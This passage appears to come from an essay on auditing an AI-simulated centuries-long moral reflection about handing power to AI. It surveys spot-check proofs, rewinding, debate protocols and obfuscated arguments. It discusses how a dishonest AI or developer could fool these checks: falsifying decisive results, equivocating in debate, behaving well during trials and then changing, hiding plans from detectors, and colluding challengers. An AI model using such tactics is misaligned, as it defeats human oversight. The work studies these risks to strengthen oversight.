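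An extreme case shows why. Suppose the rules gave "permit" if an odd number of the 200,000 sub-debates favoured a handover and "postpone" if an even number did. A developer could reverse the verdict by falsifying any one result. The other 199,999 results would not reveal the false one, and an auditor who checked 300 at random would have a 0.15 per cent chance of finding it. Chen and colleagues credit the general result to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If a computation makes many queries to a random oracle and its output depends on every answer, the verifier has to check every answer, which is as much work as making all the queries herself.

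One way round this is to add a second AI that argues the opposite case and assume that one of the two is truthful. To avoid that assumption, Chen and colleagues kept a single prover and restricted the kind of computation.

### Robustness and spot checks

A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of its oracle answers leaves its output unchanged. Chen and colleagues consider this a natural assumption when the oracle is human judgment. People make mistakes, and an output that a few mistakes could reverse would not mean much. They add that designers may be able to make a computation robust through redundancy, such as by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

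For a robust computation, the proof has four steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and fixes a list of the answers it claims the oracle gave.
2. With those answers filled in, the rest of the computation no longer depends on people. The prover uses an ordinary proof to show that the rules, applied to the claimed answers, produce the claimed verdict.
3. If the verdict is false, more than a fraction ε of the claimed answers must be false, because fewer could not have changed it.
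4. The verifier picks t of the claimed answers at random and puts the same questions to the oracle. The chance that she misses every false answer is at most (1 − ε)^t.

Guan and colleagues set t at (ln 6)/ε, or about 1.8/ε, which keeps that chance below one in six. Other parts of their protocol can fail with a combined probability of at most another one in six, so a false verdict passes a single run at most a third of the time. The chance that it passes thirteen independent runs is less than one in a million. The number of checks depends on ε and on how certain the verifier wants to be, not on the size of the computation.

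This would greatly strengthen the invented audit. Even with perfect panels, a clean sample of 300 cannot rule out about 2,000 unfaithful sub-debates, or 1 per cent of the total. But if no change to 1 per cent of the results could alter the verdict, the sample would support the verdict itself.

Both papers allow later questions to depend on earlier answers, and they count a later answer as false only if the oracle would have answered that same question differently. In a simulated history, a false result in year 10 changes the packets in year 11, and groups then discuss questions that the true history might never have raised. Even if the false result redirects all later debate, it counts as one error. Human panels count errors in the same way, because they work from the packet in the record and cannot tell that an earlier falsehood shaped it. To be robust, a reflection must therefore reach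 the same verdict even after a few false results have redirected the discussion.

Chen and colleagues give two main protocols for robust computations of this kind. The first is secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but the number of oracle questions grows with the number of levels at which answers depend on earlier answers. A history with 300 such levels could need hundreds of times as many panels. The second needs only about 2/ε questions regardless of the number of levels, but it relies on cryptographic hash functions and is secure only against provers with limited computing power. They also show that one question is enough when the oracle itself is a low-degree polynomial. That might suit a database, but nobody has shown that human judgment has this structure.

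### Rewinding the prover

Spot checks work only if the prover fixes all its claims before it learns which ones the verifier will examine. Chen and colleagues' second protocol ensures this with a hash tree similar to the one the invented developer publishes. Guan and colleagues use a different method that works when the prover is an AI model on a machine the verifier controls. The verifier saves the model's state once it has fixed its claims, then restores that state before each question, so no answer can depend on earlier questions.

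Rewinding lets their protocol combine the advantages of the earlier two. It needs on the order of 1/ε oracle questions at any depth, uses no cryptography and is secure against provers with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues also converted a leading cryptographic proof system for ordinary computations, with no oracle, to use rewinding, and its prover ran about twice as fast.

An auditor of a simulated reflection could do without most of this machinery. If several institutions hold copies of the full record before anyone draws the sample, the developer's claims are already fixed. If ordinary software schedules the sub-debates, assembles the packets and counts the votes, the auditor can repeat all of that work with little compute and needs no proof that the developer did it correctly. The votes and summaries require human judgment, and panels can check a sample of them. The auditor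 most needs the two papers' inference from a clean sample to a true verdict, which depends entirely on robustness.

### The experiment so far

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. Their oracle was an image classifier that was given only six of an image's bright pixels and identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. Each computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image, then reported whether most of the answers supported a given digit. The computations ranged from 256 oracle questions to 2^26, or about 67 million.

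The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle questions, and between 74 and 80 at every size. At the largest size, this was 840,000 times fewer than the full computation needed. The chance of accepting a false result was about one in a trillion. The number of questions barely changed with size because the median robustness, ε, stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. With an ε of 0.01, the same level of certainty would have taken about 2,800 questions. The saving required more work from the prover, which took about 60 times as long as the computation alone at the larger sizes.

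The experiment is weak evidence about simulated reflection, and Guan and colleagues are frank about its limits. They chose 50 images for which the smallest computation had an ε of at least one-eighth. No humans answered questions, and no question depended on an earlier answer. Guan and colleagues also point out that a verifier could estimate such a majority without a prover by sampling about as many answers herself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the experiment tested neither case.

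The same difficulty arises in the invented case. A verdict that is a broad majority is robust, but the auditor could get much the same support for it from sampling alone. The proof would be valuable if the verdict comes from a long history of linked debates, but nobody knows whether that history is robust.

### Whether a simulated reflection meets the conditions

The verifier in both papers has a complete description of the computation and lacks only the resources to carry it out. A developer can provide such a description by depositing the rules for scheduling and voting. But people who reflected for 300 years would probably change their institutions. If the 2030 rules forbid such changes, the simulation follows a process that humanity would probably have abandoned. If the rules let simulated groups amend them, a single amendment could alter every later step, which makes robustness less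 likely. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify a task that the verifier cannot describe, and a reflection whose participants keep changing its rules comes close to being such a task.

An oracle in these papers is also a fixed function, so it always gives the same answer to the same question, regardless of earlier questions. Human panels are less consistent. The auditor can define the true answer as the one most panels would reach, and estimate it by convening several panels per question. If two panels disagree 15 per cent of the time on every question, a single panel misses the true answer about one time in 12, and a majority of five panels misses it about one time in 200. Using five panels per question requires five times as many panels, and it does not help when panels would split evenly, because there is then no majority answer to find.

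Using one panel per question avoids the need for several but makes small errors much harder to detect. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of checks needed with noisy panels, compared with doubling it for a perfect oracle. At 15 per cent disagreement, the smallest share of wrong results that 300 panels would probably detect is about 8 per cent. The panels could therefore support the verdict only if it would stay the same after changes to that share of the results.

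Rewinding must also cover all of the prover's storage. Guan and colleagues emphasise that soundness fails if a dishonest prover has storage that the verifier does not rewind. A simulation on thousands of processors leaves traces in logs, caches and shared drives, and a web search leaves traces on someone else's server. The auditor would need to control every machine involved and cut all outside connections to question the simulator about anything outside the fixed record. Each restoration also requires copying the state of a large model, and the protocol does not account for the computing resources this takes.

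These problems are manageable, at least in principle. Robustness is harder because it depends on how moral argument develops, which the auditor cannot control.

Suppose a simulated group holds a sub-debate in year 8 on whether an artificial mind that can copy itself should have one vote for each copy. The group decides, seven to five, that all the copies should share one vote. Later groups read the summary and reasonably conclude that AI successors could never outvote the remaining humans. Over the following centuries they come to see a handover as safe, and the reflection ends in "permit". A real group would have split six to six and left the question open. Later groups would then have worried about electorates that could double overnight, and the reflection would have ended in "postpone".

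Every sub-debate after year 8 is faithful to its packet, so only one result in 200,000 is false. The simulation's local fidelity is almost perfect, but its verdict is wrong. Because one change reverses the outcome, ε must be smaller than 1/200,000. The formula (ln 6)/ε then gives more than 358,000 checks, more than there are sub-debates, so the auditor would have to check them all. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly miss the decisive sub-debate, and even a panel that received it might repeat the mistake by chance.

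Reporting a probability instead of a single verdict would not solve the problem. If the developer ran 100 histories, each with one such turning point, someone could change the turning point in every history and still alter only one result in 200,000.

A defender could reply that important arguments rarely depend on one meeting. Over 300 years, many groups would return to the question of copied voters, and some would notice what the first group had missed. The developer could encourage this by giving each major question to several groups, passing on minority reasons as well as majority conclusions, and reopening settled questions every few decades. These precautions are sensible, but five groups running on the same model may all make the same mistake, and redundancy protects much less against shared mistakes than against independent ones.

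Redundancy can also make the simulation less faithful. If real moral history depends on accidents such as who spoke first, a simulation that removes them would give a more stable answer than humanity would have reached.

The auditor needs to determine whether the reflection is robust before relying on a clean sample. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) depends on a similar assumption, that small changes in the probabilities fed into a computation do not greatly change its result. If that assumption fails, the debate protocol gives no answer rather than a false one. With spot checks, however, a reflection that is not robust can pass every check and still reach a false verdict.

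### Estimating robustness by branching

The auditor can look for fragility by changing the simulated history and rerunning it from that point. The auditor restores the simulation to its state in, say, year 100, reverses one result or rewrites a summary so that the minority's argument comes first, and lets the simulation continue for 20 years. Because two histories will drift apart by chance, the auditor also runs unaltered branches from the same state with fresh random draws. The effect of the alteration is the difference beyond that drift.

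Whether the effect grows or shrinks matters more than its initial size. Suppose one reversed result causes an extra 2 per cent of results to differ in the next decade. If the figure falls to 1 per cent in the following decade, the effect is probably fading. If it rises to 4 per cent and keeps doubling, it will reach 64 per cent by the sixth decade.

At a billion dollars for 300 years, each simulated year costs about $3.3 million. Ten altered 20-year branches and ten unaltered ones would cost about $1.3 billion, more than the original run. Simulating only a tenth of the sub-debates in each branch would reduce this to about $130 million, but with fewer sub-debates, there would be fewer chances for someone to notice and correct a mistake.

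Branching can prove that a reflection is fragile but not that it is robust, because robustness covers every possible set of changes up to the limit, including the most damaging set a dishonest developer could find. If the auditor reversed 300 random results, one per branch, and the verdict survived each time, as many as 2,000 of the sub-debates could still be decisive on their own. The test also wouldn't cover the roughly 20 billion possible pairs of changes. Running those 300 branches to the end would cost around $150 billion, since the average branch would have 150 years left. The auditor would do better to target close votes, widely read summaries and the first appearance of each major argument. Some branches should introduce an argument that appears nowhere in the record, because a missing argument could be as serious as a wrong vote.

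Shorter branches don't show what would happen in the remaining decades. A conclusion about copied voters might have no visible effect until groups began writing a constitution a century later. The auditor can extend a few branches to the end to look for delayed effects, but so few runs cannot rule them out.

Branches also measure how the simulator responds to a changed history, but the proof depends on how people would respond. A model that pulls every discussion towards the same answer, as the models in the Korean experiments tended to, will make the altered branches converge and so appear highly robust, and personas that ignored one another completely would appear even more robust.

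Human panels can check this in a few places. The auditor gives the original packet to some panels and the altered packet to others, then tests whether their results differ by as much as those of the simulated groups. With about 30 panels per version, five such comparisons would use all 300 panels in the budget, leaving none for ordinary sampling. If people respond much more strongly to the change than the personas do, the auditor should not accept the branching results as evidence of robustness.

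### Extending trust by doubling

Another AI safety proposal would build up to long reflections in stages. Developers first create an AI that imitates a capable person working for three months, a period short enough for people to check. Several copies then build and examine an imitation of the same person working for six months. If they approve it, copies of the six-month version do the same for a twelve-month version, and so on. At each stage, the checkers judge something only a little beyond their own experience.

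A period that starts at three months and doubles at each step passes 300 years at the eleventh step. If each step independently had a 99 per cent chance of preserving fidelity, all 11 would succeed about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for 300 yearly steps. The checkers might also correct small faults before they grew, particularly if different versions failed in different ways and could notice one another's mistakes.

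However, the steps are unlikely to be independent. If the three-month version overlooks a certain kind of argument, it will probably approve a six-month version that also overlooks it. People check only the first stage directly, so a blind spot they miss can pass through all the later stages. Small unnoticed shifts in the same direction can also add up from one version to the next, as they can from decade to decade in a single simulation.

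The method also assumes that several people with three months each can judge six months of one person's work. This is reasonable when the work produces something easy to check, such as a proof, but less so when each idea depends on the one before. The checkers then have to pass their understanding to one another through notes, and may lose what made the later ideas convincing. Moral reflection is especially difficult to check. A person who thinks for twice as long should sometimes reach conclusions they would have rejected earlier, and the checkers have no agreed test for whether such a change reflects insight or drift.

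A capable simulator might also behave well during its six-month trial and then change once it has the job of creating its successor. Defenders of the method accept that preventing this is the main problem for people to solve, but believe researchers can learn to detect plans to do this. Critics doubt that developers would know what to do after detecting such a plan, since training a model to stop showing the signs may only teach it to hide them. Using the detector only to reject models, and never to train them, would reduce that risk but not remove it, because a developer who keeps training new models until one passes could still end up with one whose plans the detector misses.

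Even if every stage worked, the result would be one person's thoughts over 300 years, whereas a long reflection would involve a changing society whose later members had grown up with different assumptions. No real person has reflected for 300 years, so the later stages can't be checked against a human result.

An auditor could use the early stages to test whether vouching works, because real people can work on a question for six months, a year or even four years. The auditor could ask the three-month version to judge several six-month versions, some of them altered to favour one conclusion, and compare its judgments with the work of real people over the same six months. If it approved the altered versions, the method would have failed at the first doubling. If it rejected them, the auditor could repeat the test at each doubling up to four years, which would cover the first four of the 11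 doublings.

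## Cross-examination by an opposing AI

A random sample would almost certainly miss the year 8 vote on copied voters that decided the invented reflection. An AI system trained to overturn verdicts could go straight to that vote after reading all 200,000 records. The auditor could then assign human panels to the disputed sub-debates. This applies debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge.

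### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing a holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each system gives its strongest reply instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, so the exchange follows a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle. The full case for either answer would be an enormous tree of arguments and counterarguments.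 One path through it, chosen by two strong opponents, is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two professionals is better at Go by watching them play one game.

The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, honesty is the best strategy for both sides. Irving and colleagues prove that perfect debaters could lead a simple judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the large class that interactive proofs cover. Experiments must test whether human judges and real AI systems come close to this.

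Debaters can also examine a long simulation by repeated halving, as in refereed delegation. In each round, one debater names the half that contains a mistake, so nine rounds would narrow 300 years to a single year. Checking that year may then require a person's judgment instead of arithmetic.

Their experiment used the same digit-recognition task as Guan and colleagues' test, with a judge program that was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to commit to one false digit before the game began. If the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest debater won 74.4 per cent of the time.

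### What the two sides should argue about

The auditor could have the two systems debate the verdict itself before a human panel, one arguing for "permit" and the other for "postpone". But that would be a new and much shorter deliberation by people of 2030. If the panel preferred "postpone", either the simulation might be wrong or 300 years of argument might have changed people's minds. Irving and colleagues accept that someone could trust debate about pictures but still doubt it on complex moral questions, because people may hold on to a mistaken moral sentiment despite arguments against it.

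People can settle the narrower question of whether a particular sub-debate ended as real people would have ended it by holding the discussion themselves. Suppose the challenger picks the year 8 vote and argues that real people would have noticed that an artificial mind and its copy may want different things after ten years apart. The developer's system replies that people would have thought of this and still given all the copies one shared vote. The two sides agree on a test, including the packet, the question and the result that would support each side. The auditor then gives the packet to new panels, who deliberate and vote without seeing the exchange between the two systems.

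This way, the panels measure what people do and don't have to decide which side argued better. At about 30 panels per dispute, the budget of 300 panels could cover ten disputes, or three disputes with 210 panels left for a random sample.

A successful challenge to one sub-debate doesn't overturn the verdict, because the error may not have affected the outcome. The auditor can substitute the panels' result and let the simulator continue from year 8. If the new branch still ends in "permit", the challenger can name a sub-debate in that branch and ask for another test. Each round uses more panels, so the budget would allow very few rounds.

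A challenger could also win by chance against a perfectly faithful simulation. At the assumed 15 per cent disagreement between panels, such a simulation would still contain about 16,000 results that most panels would reverse, and the challenger could win by naming any of them. The year 8 vote may be one. Thirty panels might find that average support for a shared vote is 50 per cent, compared with 58 per cent in the simulated group. But a group of twelve from an evenly divided population would produce seven or more votes in favour 39 per cent of the time, so the developer could fairly say that the simulated group was an ordinary one. The challenger would still have shown that the verdict depended on chance, which bears on the claimed probability of "permit" even if every sub-debate was faithful.

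Irving and colleagues worry about the opposite abuse, in which a dishonest debater chooses the random events in a simulation so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Halving can't expose this, because no single step is wrong. Taking the random seed from a public lottery limits this. Irving and colleagues also suggest that an honest debater could sometimes point to a quantity that drifts further than chance would allow, but they doubt that such a quantity always exists.

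The challenger should therefore be able to challenge a whole class of sub-debates. It might claim that whenever one or two personas face a confident majority, they give way more readily than people would. It would have to define the class before anyone convened a panel, and the auditor would draw cases from it at random, so the challenger would gain nothing from finding a few unlucky votes. With 100 panels, the auditor would probably detect a consistent lean of about 5 points.

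### Questioning an earlier copy

In late 2019 a team at OpenAI tested debate on short, counterintuitive physics problems, with people in all the roles. An honest debater defended the right answer, and a dishonest one defended a wrong answer. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports that the team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Early free-form debates were unreliable even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would pretend not to understand a question, or answer it with another question. When the researchers limited each round to one disputed claim, the dishonest debater changed what the claim meant.

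One question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and displace more water, so the tub would overflow. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone, whose displacement does increase, or the ice and the air, whose combined displacement does not. The tub would overflow only if the combined displacement increased. The debater meant the ice alone when the opponent questioned the increase, and the ice and the air when the opponent questioned the overflow.

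Moral arguments contain many such words. In the invented case, the developer's system might argue that copies of a mind are the same person, and that one person gets one vote. "The same person" could mean having the same memories and character. The copies are the same person in that sense on the day of copying, but that is no reason for them to share one vote ten years later, when they have grown apart. The phrase could also mean being one individual for life. That would support a single vote, but it is doubtful that the copies are the same person in this sense.

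The team's remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the software saves a copy of the debater, which the opponent may question later. The copy has no access to anything that happened after it was saved, so it can't choose the definition that suits the current stage of the argument. If its answers are consistent, the honest side attacks whichever step they make false. If they vary, the honest side shows the judge two that conflict. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes, which keeps the main debate short. In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle problems in NEXP, a larger class than PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues found it promising on several practical examples, but thought a mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

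AI systems are easy to copy, and rewinding a prover relies on the same ability to restore a saved state. An auditor could also restore the participants in the simulation. If later groups relied on the summary "copies share one vote", the challenger could restore the personas of year 8 and ask whether they had meant copies made that morning or copies made a generation ago. If most of them had meant copies made that morning, later groups built on a conclusion that the year 8 group never reached, even though every transcript looks normal.

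### Writing the whole argument out

The early theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. When computing power is limited, the honest side might need far more computation to refute a lie than the dishonest side needed to invent it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols that avoid this. The honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One side writes out the full argument, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and people judge only that step, so the number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is. Versions of the result also cover judges whose answers vary.

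Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the result covers any problem where "extremely extensive human reflection" could verify the solution. A simulated reflection fits the protocol unusually well because its record already sets out every step. At 10,000 words a seat, the challenger would have to read 24 billion words, which a machine could do. But the theorem also gives both debaters access to human judgment. In practice they would have to rely on what they had learned about people, and that knowledge is what is in doubt. A challenger that predicted people as badly as the models in the Shin-Kori replay would object to the wrong sub-debates.

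The record also leaves out the reasons for thinking each result is faithful. When the two sides argue about those reasons, they have to break a large claim into smaller ones as they go, and a dishonest debater can exploit this.

### Obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument is a long argument that both sides know to be wrong, although neither can find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this in *Debate update* with a very large number that is hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, then splits this into two claims, that it has none below some chosen value and none above it. A quick test proves that the number has factors, so at least one of these claims is false. But the honest debater can't say which without making progress on factoring the number, which is infeasible. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range, almost every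 piece the judge examines will contain no factors, as claimed.

The human debaters could build such arguments for all the physics questions in the study. The debater repeatedly chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the argument probably contains several false claims, and the debater may not know which they are. An honest argument can look the same, because it may be just as long and one mistake could ruin it too. The honest debater says that the chance of a mistake is small, the opponent says it is large, and the judge finds nothing wrong in the few steps there is time to check.

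Suppose the simulated record contains this argument for gradually handing a country's 1,000 public offices to an AI system. Handing over one office does not end self-government. If people still govern themselves after one transfer, they still do after two, and so on up to 1,000. Both debaters know that people who hold no offices no longer govern themselves, but neither can name the transfer that ended self-government. A panel asked about the step from 412 transfers to 413 would find nothing wrong with it.

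The judge can't reject every argument of this form. Some philosophers argue that an artificial mind could have experiences, because if surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, no single replacement could end the person's experience. People disagree about whether that argument is sound, and its form doesn't settle the question. The moral case may even be harder than the one about factors, because a number has definite factors whether or not anyone can find them, while there may be no exact office at which self-government ends.

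Errors of fidelity can take the same form. If the drift is one point per decade, the challenger may be able to show that the final figure is implausible but not that any single decade is wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by no longer requiring the opponent to find the mistake. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one of these claims, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn. This repeats, and people judge the last claim. To earn a reward, the prover must be right about the direction of the error, and the amount depends on how far off the estimate was.

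The estimator could give each transfer between the 1,000 offices a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving self-government. Those estimates allow for one failure somewhere, so the estimator can consistently deny the conclusion. Suppose the prover picks the transfer from office 412 to office 413, and the panel accepts it. The estimate was wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing. To win, the prover would have to find a transfer where the estimator was badly wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can produce probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth on average, using not much more computation than the prover.

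An estimator could use the same tactic against a correct argument, so the protocol guarantees success only for stable arguments. Suppose the true answer to each smaller claim is replaced by a wrong one with probability at most ε, where the errors may be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. When ρ is low, small doubts about the claims produce only a small doubt about the conclusion.

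Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. To reverse the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, which gives a ρ of 4. In the invented case, reversing a simple majority of 64 per cent would mean changing 28,000 of the 128,000 favourable results, so ρ would be about 4.6. A chain of 300 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 300, because if each step has a 1-in-300 chance of being wrong, then in the worst case one of them is certain to be wrong. The argument about offices has a ρ of about 1,000.

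If the conclusion depends entirely on one claim, however, as with the vote on copied voters, ρ is only 1, because the conclusion is wrong exactly as often as that claim is. Random spot checks are hopeless there, but a debate could work well, provided both sides can see that the vote was decisive.

Some ethical arguments would therefore meet the condition. An argument with four or five premises has a ρ of at most four or five, and so does a case that rests on many considerations, most of which support it comfortably. Long arguments in which every premise is necessary and most arguments that proceed by small steps would fail the condition. A 300-year reflection would probably contain many of both.

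The condition is harder to meet in deeper debates. Repeatedly dividing 200,000 sub-debates into tens takes six levels. With a ρ of 4 at each level, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of only 1 part in 16,384. The bound on the estimator's computing effort has to rise with the square of that number to preserve so small an advantage. Real systems might do better than the theorem guarantees, but the paper doesn't test any debaters.

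Stability also doesn't show how reliable the individual considerations are. A simulated group might list twelve reasons to deny artificial minds a vote, all resting on the intuition that only living bodies can feel. Because they share a source, the twelve together justify little more confidence than one would alone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* observes that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

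The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. An auditor could accept that for a "permit" verdict, since a wrong rejection causes delay, while a wrong acceptance may be irreversible. The developer's system should therefore be the prover, and the challenger should be the estimator. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the co-authors found and corrected the error, as the July 2026 version explains.

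### Experiments with judges

Most tests of debate imitate a gap in knowledge by giving the debaters a text that the judge can't read. In the early 2020s, debates of one or two turns about long stories did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges could question the debaters, who could quote from the story, and debate did improve accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found a further benefit from training models to win debates against copies of themselves.

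*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main experiments of 2023 and 2024. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing one adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and better still when the debaters were more capable. That is an easy standard to beat, because such an adviser is wrong half the time. In real use, people would usually be judging a system that they know is right more often than they are.

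A second paper, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), tests that situation. In it, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The AI model, a version of GPT-3.5, got 75 per cent right on its own. People who could talk to the model got 69 per cent. People who also read a short argument for each of the two answers got 73 per cent, which was not significantly different from the model alone. They would have done at least as well by accepting the model's answers.

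In the main study, 106 freelancers checked answers from GPT-4 by searching online, and half of them also had the model's advice on what to look up. The advice did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple methods, and much stronger models now exist. Debates over several turns might do better.

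They also re-examined a 2022 study in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people on their own. On factual questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had shorter conversations with the model, averaging 4.5 turns against 5.6. This suggests that participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy can raise scores without any real checking, and offers no protection against a capable system that is wrong.

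Judges can correctly reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, by objecting to something that was not a flaw. *FindTheFlaws* supplies solutions with experts' notes on the actual errors, so researchers can check the judges' reasons. An auditor should likewise compare the panels' reasons with the challenger's. If the panels reverse the vote on copied voters because they find voting by machines distasteful, the challenger's win does not show that it was right about what the simulation missed.

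All of these experiments had answer keys, and none used a contested moral question. Debates about fidelity are easier to test, because researchers can take the answers from deliberations that have already taken place. An auditor could give a challenger the simulated changes of opinion from the America in One Room study and ask which of them went the wrong way. Only some did, so the test would also expose a challenger that objects to everything. The auditor would need deliberations whose results the challenger had not seen in training.

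### Errors that an opponent could exploit or miss

Convening more panels reduces random variation, but it can't correct a mistake that most panels make. Such mistakes matter more in a debate than in a random sample. If 5 per cent of questions mislead most panels, they will make up about 5 per cent of a random sample, whereas a dishonest debater who knows which they are can steer every dispute towards one. Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, consider ways to make debate tolerate a limited share of such errors, including methods similar to cross-examination. They expect these measures to help only partly.

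The panels' mistakes matter less because the simulation is meant to be faithful to how people think. If most people in 2030 would misjudge a small probability, a faithful simulation of them should misjudge it too, so the panels' mistake is part of the right answer. This defence works for sub-debates in the first simulated decade but not for year 240, when people may no longer make the same mistakes.

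Persuasion is a related danger. Irving and colleagues admit that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive. Rewarding both systems for honesty would not help, because nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, and the two systems could agree on a lie. Irving and colleagues prefer to keep the systems opposed, keep statements short, and ask judges for their opinion after each statement. If the judges' opinions still swing with each statement at the end, the result reflects only which system spoke last.

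Panels that never see the two systems argue are safe from that kind of influence, but they still read a packet that the simulator wrote. A persuasive simulator could word the packet so that real people reach the same result as the personas, and the panels would then confirm the simulation for the wrong reason. To test for this, the challenger can write a second packet from the same facts and check with the developer's system that neither version contains a falsehood. The auditor can then divide the panels between the two packets. If the results differ, the wording has influenced the vote.

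Debate also needs one side to tell the truth, which *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) calls a strong assumption. Robust computations can be checked without this assumption, as the proofs based on spot checks show. The paper offers another alternative, in which whoever supplies a human judgment signs it digitally, so that a prover can show that its result rests on genuine human answers. This doesn't help with a simulated reflection, because most of the answers never came from a human.

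The assumption is especially doubtful when the question is whether AI systems should inherit the future. If both systems favoured "permit", perhaps because of similar training, the challenger could contest harmless sub-debates and leave alone the ones that produced the verdict. The auditor can test for this by planting errors in a copy of the record, 50 that push towards "permit" and 50 that push towards "postpone". A challenger that found 45 of one kind and 25 of the other would be unsuitable. An even score is weaker evidence that the challenger is suitable, because a capable system might recognise the planted errors and report only those. Keeping part of the budget for checking randomly chosen sub-debates protects against a challenger that leaves errors unreported.

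An honest challenger may also miss an objection because it has the same blind spots as the simulator. Irving and colleagues want debaters of equal strength, since a much stronger one might win with lies that the other could not refute, and the easiest way to match them is to use two copies of one model. But if that model never thinks of an objection to shared votes, the objection will be missing from both the 200,000 records and the challenger's case. People can supply some of the missing objections. Before a panel opens its packet, the auditor can ask the members to write down every consideration they think relevant, and then search the record for each one.

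## Comparing simulators built independently

A second team could build its own simulator from a different model and run the same reflection, since one model may produce objections that another never does. If a quirk of the first simulator had led to "permit", a simulator without that quirk would be less likely to reach the same result. Agreement would therefore be evidence against that explanation, though weaker evidence if the two simulators tend to make the same mistakes.

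### What agreement is worth

Suppose each simulator has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, meaning that it reports the verdict humanity would have been less likely to reach. If p is that chance and ρ is the correlation between the two simulators' errors, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and both simulators are wrong 4 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, the second term adds 9.6 points, raising this to 13.6 per cent. The chance that both are right also rises by 9.6 points, from 64 to 73.6 per cent. Because there are only two possible verdicts, two wrong simulators always give the same one.

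| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | They disagree | An agreed verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 per cent | 32.0 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 0.2 | 7.2 per cent | 25.6 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 0.6 | 13.6 per cent | 12.8 per cent | 84 per cent |
| 1 | 20.0 per cent | 0 per cent | 80 per cent |

Suppose two simulators are each right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. If they agree, confidence in their answer rises only from 80 to 84 per cent, and the second simulator might cost another billion dollars.

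Comparing individual sub-debates has the same weakness. Assuming the same figures, a second simulator would contradict the first on 80 per cent of the first one's errors if the two made errors independently, but on only 32 per cent if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every model shares an error that shifts their average answer without causing any disagreement.

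Adding more simulators helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.6, the average of five simulators is about as precise as the average of 1.5 independent ones, and adding more simulators cannot raise that figure above 1.7. The formula describes the precision of an average and does not determine how often all the simulators are wrong at once. Suppose three simulators are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.6 between every pair. Depending on how their errors overlap, all three could be wrong together between 7.2 and 13.6 per cent of the time. A unanimous verdict could then be right between 83 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if the errors were independent.

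### Programs written separately

Engineers relied on this kind of agreement long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and acts on the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, they should rarely fail together.

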